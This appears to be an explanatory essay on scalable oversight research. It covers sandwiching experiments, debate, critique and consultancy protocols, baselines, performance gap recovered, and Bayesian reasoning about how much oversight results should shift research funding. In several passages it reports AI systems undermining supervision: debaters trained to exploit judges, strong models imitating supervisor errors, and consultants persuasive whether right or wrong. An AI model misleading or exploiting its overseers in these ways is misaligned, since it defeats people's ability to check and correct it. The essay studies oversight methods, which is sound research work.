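# How Sandwiching Evidence Should Guide Investment in Oversight Research

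## Scalable oversight, sandwiching and the agendas they test

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways for a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, to reliably judge or train a more capable AI system. Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing these methods on existing AI systems. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than its supervisors but worse than a group of experts. The supervisors work with the model, and the experts come in only at the end to check how well the supervision went. The results bear on which lines of oversight research deserve money, staff and computing time.

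### The supervision problem

Suppose a patient with a torn knee ligament asks a model whether to have surgery, and the model recommends it in fluent prose that cites clinical trials. A surgeon could say whether those trials enrolled similar patients and whether the model left out a good alternative. The patient can tell little more than that the answer is clear and addresses the question. A tenant who asks a model about a clause in a lease has the same problem.

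Training on bad judgments does wider damage than a single bad answer, which harms one patient. Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, observes that this works very well when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It contrasts this with a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no rater could reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. If patients rated surgical answers, training would favour whatever patients find convincing. Convincing advice is often sound, but when it isn't, training would still reinforce it.

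*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise a good one. Other tasks are harder still to supervise, because a person cannot recognise a good answer even with an explanation attached. The surgical question is of this last kind for the patient but not for the surgeon, and that difference makes an experiment possible today.

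### How a sandwiching experiment works

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021 as practice for supervising models that outperform all their potential supervisors. Her design uses a model whose capability falls between those of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as it would if the more capable group supervised it. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people with a dictionary and almost no French might supervise a model that translates French. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed the proposal into a research programme and ran a small proof-of-concept trial.

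The design depends on keeping the experts, and any data from them, entirely out of the training process, a condition Cotra endorsed in the discussion of her proposal. Bowman and colleagues also exclude existing written material. In their medical example, non-clinicians try to make a model give only appropriate advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Without this condition, researchers could simply fine-tune the model on a large collection of expert advice. That might produce a good medical model, but it would provide little evidence about oversight, because no such collection will exist for tasks at which the model outperforms every expert.

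The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different approaches until they are convinced that the model performs reliably. The experts then review its behaviour and compare it with a model trained under their careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They eventually want a method that succeeds on the first attempt, without correction from experts.

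Each time researchers adjust their method after consulting the experts' verdict, a little expert knowledge leaks into the choice of method. This is easy to overlook. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against the true answers many times during development. As a partial safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

Few experiments follow the full design. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used a test set with known answers in place of the experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, also replaced the human non-experts with weaker language models, which cost less and allow faster repetition. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the basic roles and applies them to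 people who direct a coding model although they can neither fully specify nor check the software they want.

A sandwiching project therefore needs the following parts:

- a measure of success that the researchers trust, either from experts or from known answers;
- a model that can outperform its supervisors at the task;
- a protocol, meaning a specified procedure by which the supervisors use AI help to evaluate AI outputs;
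- room for improvement, so that simple supervision leaves the model well short of what it could do.

These requirements conflict. Suppose the model reads a whole document, the supervisors see only short passages, and people who have read everything mark the answers. This setup measures success very well, but the supervisors' weakness is artificial because they could overcome it by spending an hour with the document. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between model and supervisors should ideally come from differences in reasoning, knowledge and other abilities, since superhuman systems would differ from people in those respects too. Such gaps are harder to arrange and make the answers harder to mark. The design may not work at all on moral questions, because experts can disagree without any of them being mistaken, which leaves no agreed expert standard for marking the answers.

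### What the agendas propose

An oversight agenda is a research programme built on one main idea for scalable oversight. Most agendas produce protocols with a judge, the person or weaker model that gives the verdict.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. In the knee case, one system recommends surgery and cites a trial. The other replies that the trial enrolled only professional athletes, a point small enough for the patient to check. The agenda rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to fast computation can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed answer. If two debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle every problem in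 PSPACE, which contains NP and which computer scientists believe is far larger. The result assumes idealised judges and perfect play. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Critique is simpler: a model points out flaws in an answer, and the judge considers these criticisms before deciding. This relies on people being able to recognise many errors that they would not have found alone. But a criticism can also be wrong in ways the judge misses. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by having another system criticise the criticism, and so on.

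Task decomposition splits a question that is too hard for the supervisor into parts that are not. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the basic form, factored cognition, as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks, each solvable in a manageable time. Two training schemes build on the idea:

- Iterated amplification combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard question, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises it.
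- Recursive reward modelling starts from models that predict human preferences and uses them to give feedback to other models. In the description by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, successively more capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems.

Both schemes fail on questions that cannot be answered by checking each part separately. The patient could check the cost of the operation, the length of the recovery and the source of each trial, and still be unable to weigh them together.

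Research on weak-to-strong generalisation tries to improve how the strong model learns, without strengthening its supervisor. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, errors included, and hope that it performs better than those labels. Burns and colleagues say this might work because the strong model has already acquired most of the relevant knowledge in its earlier training, so the supervisor only has to draw it out. The strong model could also learn to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. They warn that this danger may be greater with future systems, which will probably represent human behaviour in detail.

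### Baselines for judging a protocol

Whether a protocol looks useful depends on the baseline it is compared with. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge decides without any AI help. If debate does not beat direct answering, the debaters have not helped the judge.

Consultancy is a baseline in which one AI system argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in a similar position, although nobody assigns an ordinary chatbot the wrong answer half the time. The even split has a large effect on the scores, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant gets exactly half the questions right. Any protocol that offers a second point of view therefore starts with an advantage,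 and Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

Open consultancy removes the handicap by letting the consultant argue for the answer it chose. In the DeepMind experiments, the consultant chose correctly on 84 per cent of the text questions where it and the judge had the same information, so a judge could score 84 per cent on those questions by always agreeing. A protocol that beats consultancy may therefore still score lower than always deferring to the consultant. Recchia and colleagues urge researchers to compare protocols with deference for this reason, and because judges in real use will often know that the model is usually right.

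Judges in the DeepMind study found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training on such verdicts would risk reinforcing the errors the model already makes, a drawback of deference that average accuracy conceals. Open consultancy could also be a tougher baseline than it was in that study, where Kenton and colleagues only prompted the consultant. The researcher Fabien Roger, whose 2024 proposal is the source of the term, wanted developers to train the consultant on the judge's approval, which would make it more persuasive.

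### Performance gap recovered

Studies of weak-to-strong generalisation usually report performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR combines three scores on the same test: the weak supervisor's, the strong model's after training on the supervisor's labels, and the strong model's after training on true labels, which is the ceiling.

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model with true labels − weak supervisor)

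Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the questions right, the strong model reaches 70 per cent with the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 85 per cent. The method has recovered 10 points of a 25-point gap, a PGR of 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues recovered about half the gap on language tasks when they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. They recovered nearly 80 per cent after adding a training term that encourages confident predictions. The results were much poorer on data for training chat assistants. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that methods devised by AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods tuned by hand.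 When they tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production model at Anthropic, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

Because PGR is a ratio, a narrow gap can make a trivial gain look large. With a supervisor at 60 per cent and a ceiling of 62 per cent, a gain of one percentage point gives a PGR of 0.5. Measuring the ceiling also requires true labels, so researchers can calculate PGR only on tasks where someone knows the answers, which excludes the tasks for which the method is ultimately intended.

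### The decisions at stake

An experiment in this field can inform five kinds of decision, which differ in who takes them and in what a mistake costs.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start an agenda | Researchers, research leads, grantmakers | Some months of a few people's time, or a missed opportunity |
| Continue it | Team leads, and grantmakers at renewal | Another round of work on an idea that fails |
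| Scale it up | Company leadership, large funders, government institutes | Staff and computing time lost to other agendas |
| Stop it | Whoever pays for it | Loss of a sound idea and of the team that understood it |
| Rely on it in deployment | The company that deploys the model, sometimes with outside reviewers | Harm to users and the public from errors that the oversight missed |

When Cotra published her proposal, her employer had not settled the first of these decisions. It was unsure whether to prioritise such work, or how to fund it. Kenton and colleagues recommended continuing research on debate, although it had shown little or no advantage over direct answering on tasks where judge and debaters had the same information. They had tested debate only by prompting, and wanted to see debaters trained on the judge's verdicts before drawing a firmer conclusion. Burns and colleagues called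 their results highly encouraging for further research but declined to recommend the methods for practical use.

Relying on an oversight method in deployment requires a different standard of evidence from the other four decisions. A company that does so has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An average gain in judge accuracy can justify another year of research, but it is not enough for a safety case, because a judge can improve on average and still miss the rare answer that does serious harm.

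## How far one result should change a belief

Continuing an agenda and relying on it in deployment depend on different claims, but readers often treat one sandwiching result as settling all of these:

- this implementation works on this task;
- the protocol works at this capability gap, so other judges and models about as far apart would get similar results;
- the protocol improves the training or monitoring of current models;
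- the protocol will work on models whose answers no expert can check.

### What one debate study supports

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. On 976 programming problems, with two Qwen models as debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 percentage points over open consultancy. If the critic made no difference, a gap at least that large would have a probability below 0.001 (the p-value). With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7 points, with an equally low p-value. This is strong evidence that the implementation works on these problems.

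The evidence about the capability gap is weaker. The researchers tried five pairings of a debater with a less capable judge. Debate helped in three and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped where the debater was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is a more specific advantage than greater general ability. Elasky and colleagues call this pattern a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish it.

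Other experiments also show how much the results depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. With the weakest judge, the protocol beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average, but with two stronger judges it did slightly worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues showed people and weaker models debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

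Evidence can be weaker for a question that differs only slightly from the one tested. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a different point within the topic they had seen debated, accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent. They describe this as transfer, but their reported p-value of 1.0 provides no statistical support for that.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the judge's verdicts, so their result is only indirect evidence about training. In the three successful pairings, debate made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution. That would help in training, but training also rewards debaters for adapting to the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

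The study offers very little evidence about models that no expert can check. Elasky and colleagues chose problems whose answers a program could verify, because they needed the true answers to score the judge. They say they tested a narrower prerequisite of the safety case for debate, and that it is still an open question whether the mechanism carries over to tasks without such verification.

### From one setting to another

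The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, argues that even a perfect trial can show only that a treatment works somewhere, for some members of the population in the study. In her example, trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved reading scores, but scores hardly improved when California cut its class sizes almost in half. The widely accepted explanation is that smaller classes still helped, but California needed twice as many teachers and classrooms within a year, and the resulting fall in quality cancelled the benefit.

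Similarly, a critic in a debate might continue to help the judge as models improve, while the proposer's growing skill at persuasion cancels that help. Cartwright thinks that predictions about a new setting usually have to rely on a stable tendency, a contribution that a cause makes even when other causes offset it. Establishing such a tendency requires statistics as well as some understanding of how the cause works and what can counteract it.

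Elasky and colleagues collected some evidence of this kind by reviewing transcripts. In the two failed pairings, judges checked solutions for themselves much less often after a critic objected, and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. For anyone considering a new judge, this finding is probably more useful than the 14-point gain, because it suggests something to test before relying on the protocol.

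### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule determines how much a result should change a belief. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.

odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

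The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The same result has a different ratio for each claim. A 14-point gain would be very unlikely if the critic were useless on those programming problems, so the ratio is large for the claim that the critic helps on them. But a protocol that will fail on models whose work experts can't check could easily succeed on programming problems today. Suppose, with invented figures, that a positive result today has a probability of 0.6 if the protocol will work on such models and 0.4 if it won't. The ratio is then 1.5, and someone who gave the protocol a 0.2 probability of working on them should raise that only to about 0.27.

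### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a research lead gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that a protocol's underlying idea is sound, meaning that an adequate implementation would help judges at the capability gap under test. If the idea is sound and the implementation is adequate, the experiment has a 0.9 probability (its power) of giving a positive result. Otherwise, a positive result can come only from chance, with a probability of 0.05.

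Suppose the implementation has an even chance of being adequate, and imagine 1,000 ideas of this kind, each with one test:

- Of the 400 sound ideas, 200 get an adequate test, which gives 180 positives and 20 nulls.
- The other 200 sound ideas get an inadequate test, which gives 10 positives and 190 nulls.
- The 600 unsound ideas give 30 positives and 570 nulls.

Of the 780 null results, 210 come from sound ideas, so a null result should lower the research lead's belief that an idea is sound from 0.4 to about 0.27. Of the 220 positive results, 190 come from sound ideas, so a positive result should raise that belief from 0.4 to about 0.86.

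Bayes' rule gives the same answers. If the idea is sound, the probability of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, so the probability of a null is 0.525. If the idea is unsound, the probability of a null is 0.95. The likelihood ratio of a null is therefore 0.525 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.55. The table adds the case in which the implementation is almost certainly adequate.

| Probability that the implementation is adequate | Likelihood ratio of a null | Belief after a null | Likelihood ratio of a positive | Belief after a positive |
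|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 9.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 17 | 0.92 |

Doubts about the implementation matter far more after a null result than after a positive one. If a test is as likely to be adequate as not, 190 of the 210 sound ideas that produced null results had an inadequate test. A positive result is harder to attribute to a poor implementation, because an inadequate test of a sound idea seldom produces one.

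Doubt about the implementation still weakens a positive result somewhat because, like low power, it reduces the chance of detecting a sound idea, here from 0.9 to 0.475. *The N-Pact Factor* calls it a common misconception that power stops mattering once a result is significant. Low power makes true positives rarer but leaves false positives as frequent, so a larger share of positives are false.

People who start with different beliefs can still agree on a likelihood ratio. Doctors rely on this when they read diagnostic tests. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, notes that likelihood ratios depend little on how common the condition is, so clinicians can apply them in different settings. Similarly, a funder who gave the idea only a 0.1 chance could accept the ratio of 9.5 and raise that chance to about 0.51.

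People may still disagree about whether the experiment was implemented adequately. An enthusiast can always blame a null result on the judges or the prompts. Philosophers call the assumption that these were adequate an auxiliary hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such hypotheses need evidence of their own. The estimate of adequacy should therefore come from checks on the experiment, preferably ones made before anyone knew the result.

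### Studies that share a weakness

Likelihood ratios from several experiments can be multiplied only if the experiments are independent, and oversight experiments often are not. Suppose five teams test the idea in the worked example and all get null results. If each team independently had a 50% chance of an adequate implementation, belief in the idea should fall from 0.4 to about 0.03. But if all five used the same pool of judges, and the doubt was whether those judges were capable enough, then either every test was adequate or none was. In that case the five nulls lower the belief only to 0.25, barely lower than after the first, and more nulls from the same judges would not lower it further.

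A shared flaw can also inflate positive results. Suppose the five teams, still using the same judges, all get positive results on one dataset, and there is a one in ten chance that the dataset contains a flaw that makes the protocol look good whether or not it works. The belief after five positive results is then about 0.71, the same as after one.

Research on debate has relied heavily on QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Bowman and colleagues used it with a time limit, while other experiments let the debaters read the passage but not the judge. In those experiments, debate sometimes beat consultancy. Elasky and colleagues note that this advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. If so, another positive result with hidden passages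 would add little to the case that debate helps judges check arguments.

The same problem can be easy to miss in a single study with a large sample. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, but these came from 200 debates on ten topics, with the same model on both sides. The verdicts are good evidence of how those judges respond to those debates, but much weaker evidence about other topics and debaters.

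*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Someone who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be overconfident, because an error in the theory would undermine all ten. Bowkis and colleagues add that some shared weaknesses are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, while others remain unknown.

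Philosophers have argued over whether varied evidence is always better. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) examines the view that positive results from several independent instruments confirm a hypothesis more than positive results from one. Its model assumes that an unreliable instrument gives random answers, so consistent answers from one instrument are a sign that it is reliable. Under that assumption, repeating a test with the same instrument can sometimes confirm the hypothesis more than using a different one.

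*The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replaces random instruments with systematically biased ones. This change restores the usual preference for varied evidence, although more independence still does not always mean stronger confirmation. Osimani and Landes also model bias and find that the preference holds in most realistic cases. A flawed dataset or an unsuitable pool of judges is more like a biased instrument than a random one, because it would probably mislead each new team in the same direction. For oversight research, a second dataset is therefore usually more valuable than a second run on the first.

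### Publication bias

These calculations all assume that the reader sees every result. If researchers publish positive results more readily than nulls, a tally of published studies will favour the protocol even if each study is sound. Suppose five teams independently test the idea from the worked example, each with an even chance of an adequate implementation, and the reader learns only that at least one team got a positive result. The reader's belief should rise to about 0.74 rather than 0.86, because at least one false positive is more likely in five attempts than in one.

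Researchers can also turn a null into a positive by choosing among analyses, outcomes or prompts after seeing the data. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, defines this bias as the share of would-be nulls that researchers report as positives. If that share is one in five, a single positive in the worked example raises the belief only to about 0.62. A reported null should still change the belief as much as it would without the bias, because the bias removes the same fraction of nulls whether or not the idea is sound. Ioannidis gives AI methods for analyzing data as an example of work where the methods are still experimental and researchers report only the best results. Oversight researchers have a similar freedom when they choose prompts, models and judges.

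Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's model makes every kind of study look weak, even a meta-analysis. Part of the dispute is whether to treat all significant results alike. The worked example does, so it would give the human result of Carro and colleagues (p = 0.028) the same weight as a result with a p-value below 0.001. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that bias limits what even a very low p-value can show. If the starting belief is 0.4 and one in five results that would have been null is reported as positive, even an experiment with no chance errors could not raise the belief above about 0.77.

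Selection can also favour null results. Ioannidis observes that a null becomes attractive to publish once another team has made a prominent positive claim, so a field can swing between strong claims and strong refutations. Oversight researchers publish some nulls, including the two failed pairings of Elasky and colleagues, but readers cannot tell how many others remain unpublished.

Replication raises the probability that a finding is true, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They also cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently. They name publication bias as one of several causes. An oversight team that wants to replicate a debate result should change the dataset, the judges and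 the debaters where it can, since reusing the original ones would repeat any flaws in them.

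## What the positive results support

### People with a chatbot

The first test of sandwiching used a very simple protocol. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and let them question an error-prone chatbot however they liked. Half the questions came from MMLU, which contains practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other half came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had a limit of five minutes. Five people worked on each dataset, and each answered 100 questions.

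With the chatbot's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did on their own. These figures exclude one person on each dataset. Without help, the person excluded on MMLU scored 84 per cent, against 57 per cent for the other four, and the person excluded on QuALITY scored 89 per cent, against 49 per cent. Both scores beat the model's best result, so they did not fit a design that needs supervisors who know less than the model. Excluding them was reasonable, but each result is based on only four people.

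Bowman and colleagues argue that a success of this kind is nearly as good as one in which people retrain the model, because developers could probably train the model on the answers people reach with its help. Whether this training would work depends on how people reach those answers.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that participants took an average of 4.52 turns in MMLU conversations that ended in a right answer, against 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when participants had not consulted the chatbot at all. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the chatbot contributed to the gain. Recchia and colleagues think a simpler strategy may explain part of it, with people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and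 otherwise accepting the chatbot's.

The turn counts are weaker evidence for this than they look. People presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong whether or not talking helps. The 399 conversations also came from four people and the same 100 questions, so they are not independent, and the p-value is probably too low. Still, the simple strategy would be enough to produce a result like this.

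In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, a person knows 40 answers and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55. A model gets 30 of those 40 right and 35 of the other 60, so it scores 65. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the other 60, together they score 75. That is 10 points more than the model and 20 more than the person alone, even though the person has not assessed any of the model's answers.

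gain over the model = share of questions the person knows × the model's error rate on those questions

Here the gain is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 points. If the model instead gets all 40 familiar questions right and 54 of the other 60, the pair scores 94, the same as the model alone, and the person has approved all six of its mistakes.

The strategy stops being oversight as models improve because it catches only errors the person could have corrected without any protocol, and a better model makes fewer of those. Training on the person's answers would not help much either, because the label is the model's own answer on every question the person didn't know.

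On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy in either the original data or the replication. They argue that people can't already know the answer to a question about a story they haven't had time to read, so the strategy didn't help there. That makes QuALITY the better evidence that people did more than just accept the chatbot's replies. But participants could also spend their five minutes reading parts of the story, an easy check that a supervisor who lacks expertise doesn't have.

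Both datasets support the claim that this implementation worked on these questions. They provide little evidence about other gaps in ability and no direct evidence about training. Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment mainly as proof that suitable tasks for sandwiching exist, and the result was enough to show that.

### Debate and the choice of baseline

In early debate experiments on QuALITY, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer the questions. The positive results came from later experiments that hid the passage from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between stronger models helped weaker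 judges, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped the judges further.

Kenton and colleagues then extended the work to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the study, debate could even lower accuracy when nothing was hidden from the judge and the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. The results from 2023 and 2024 therefore provide little support for the claim that debate works at a given gap in reasoning or knowledge.

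The baseline also made debate look better than it should have, because the consultants in the studies by Michael, Khan and their colleagues argued for assigned answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of a consultant's right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones (again, invented figures). For open consultancy, we also need the share of questions on which the consultant picks the right answer, and we can use the DeepMind figure of 84 per cent.

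- Assigned consultancy: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60
- Open consultancy: 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.80

If the same judge scores 0.75 with debate, debate beats assigned consultancy by 15 points and loses to open consultancy by 5, although only the baseline differs between the two comparisons.

Assigned consultancy is still useful because it exposes a judge who accepts 70 per cent of wrong answers. But a company considering replacing a single trusted assistant with a debate needs to know about the 5-point loss, which a comparison with assigned consultancy would not reveal.

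Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for their own simple protocols, and they knew of no public test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. None of the three 2026 debate studies described below provides such a result, because two used only AI judges and the one with human judges used assigned rather than open consultancy.

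### A critic added to open consultancy

Elasky and colleagues chose the tougher baseline, so their debates differed from it only in adding a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores low. Besides the gain on programming problems, they found gains on the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 of 14.0 points with two Gemini models and 15.7 points with two Claude models. In the two pairings where debate failed, the differences were 1.4 points (p = 0.23) and −0.2 points (p = 0.93).

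Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the gain probably did not come merely from more computing time or more text for the judge to read.

Removing the rebuttals, however, made no measurable difference, so the critic's opening statement had produced the whole gain. Funders can therefore treat the study as evidence for critique at least as much as for debate, since what distinguishes debate is that each side answers the other. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

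The judge's own contribution is also uncertain. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so simply recording whether the critic agreed with the solution would have worked about as well. The transcripts show that the judges did check the solutions, which would matter a great deal with a critic that raised false objections. But these critics seldom raised any, and their errors were mostly approvals of bad solutions. The study therefore shows that a weak judge can make good use of an honest second opinion, but leaves open how the judge would handle a dishonest one.

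The results also count against simply claiming that a protocol works "at this capability gap". Measured by how many programming problems each model solved alone, the gap was 8.5 points for the pairing where debate helped, and 8.7 and 13.2 points for the two where it didn't. A team that wants to reuse this protocol would do better to measure, on its own tasks, how well the critic and the judge each tell right solutions from wrong ones. This requires some problems with known answers.

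### Consultants who settle the question themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compared discussion with debate on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the discussions, the models had up to five turns to look for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. In the debates, they had to keep their original positions. Judges reached 62.1 per cent accuracy after the discussions and 49.2 per cent after the debates. Discussion did better in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset, judge and pair of models, and in eight of these the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

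The study reports enough comparisons to show how far the size of the gain depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Accuracy of baseline | Gain from disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% | +42.5 points |
| Debate | 49.2% | +12.9 points |
| Two consultants who argue separately | 57.0% | +5.1 points |
| Always accepting the stronger consultant's answer | 64.6% | −2.5 points |

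The first row exaggerates the benefit, because judges without help had to choose among all the options, while judges with help started with two answers, one of them correct. A coin toss between those two would be right half the time, and debate did no better in this study, so a win over debate means little. The result in the last row requires no protocol, only a record of which model is usually right, because the same model in each pair was stronger on all three datasets.

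The judge had little effect on the results. When the two models agreed on an answer, GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted it in 605 of 607 cases. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 alone was right 63.6 per cent of the time when it disagreed with GPT-4o. After the two had talked, GPT-4o-mini was right only 38.6 per cent of the time. Since it nearly always accepted their agreed answer, the models must have agreed on a wrong one in about six cases out of ten.

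The researchers assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably. Their proof that collaboration beats debate for weak judges also requires consultants whose confidence roughly matches how often they are right. If those assumptions hold, the experiment supports a method for getting better answers from two models, at least with the open-source pair, where discussion also scored higher than the stronger model did alone. The experiment is poor evidence about supervision, because a judge who accepts whatever two models agree on offers no protection when they agree on something false.

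### People as judges

The human evidence from 2026 comes from five experiments by Carro and colleagues, with 507 participants in total. The questions were about scientific and technical developments, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate and chose again. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single consultant. Sixteen switched to the true statement, and 18 switched away from it.

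This is good evidence that reading a debate helped these people with these questions. It is less certain that it helped more than consultancy. The debate group started at 41 per cent and the consultancy group at 51 per cent, so the debate group had more room to improve. They finished at 58 and 49 per cent. That final difference could be due to chance, since the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −6 to +24 points. The difference in gains is larger, at about 19 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36 before correcting for the number of comparisons.

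Most of the improvement came from people who began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. Accuracy among those who began with the correct belief rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither change is individually statistically significant after correction. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate, which is a strong argument against relying on a single persuasive assistant that may be wrong half the time.

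Carro and colleagues also grouped individual verdicts into panels of three. When panels weighted votes by confidence, their accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent (p = 0.028), the highest final accuracy for human judges. But the researchers formed these panels after the fact, partly from people in the main debate experiment. The result suggests that such panels could be an inexpensive addition to the protocol, but it does not independently confirm that debate works.

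An open consultant would probably have been hard to beat here. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5, their debater, would have picked the true statement by itself. But Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models they used as a weaker judge, was right 93 per cent of the time on the same dataset before it saw any debate. A person who copied its answers would have done far better than the 58 per cent that people reached after reading a debate. This comparison assumes that the model answers honestly, which a supervisor cannot take for granted. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to prefer debate to deferring to the model on questions that current models already answer well.

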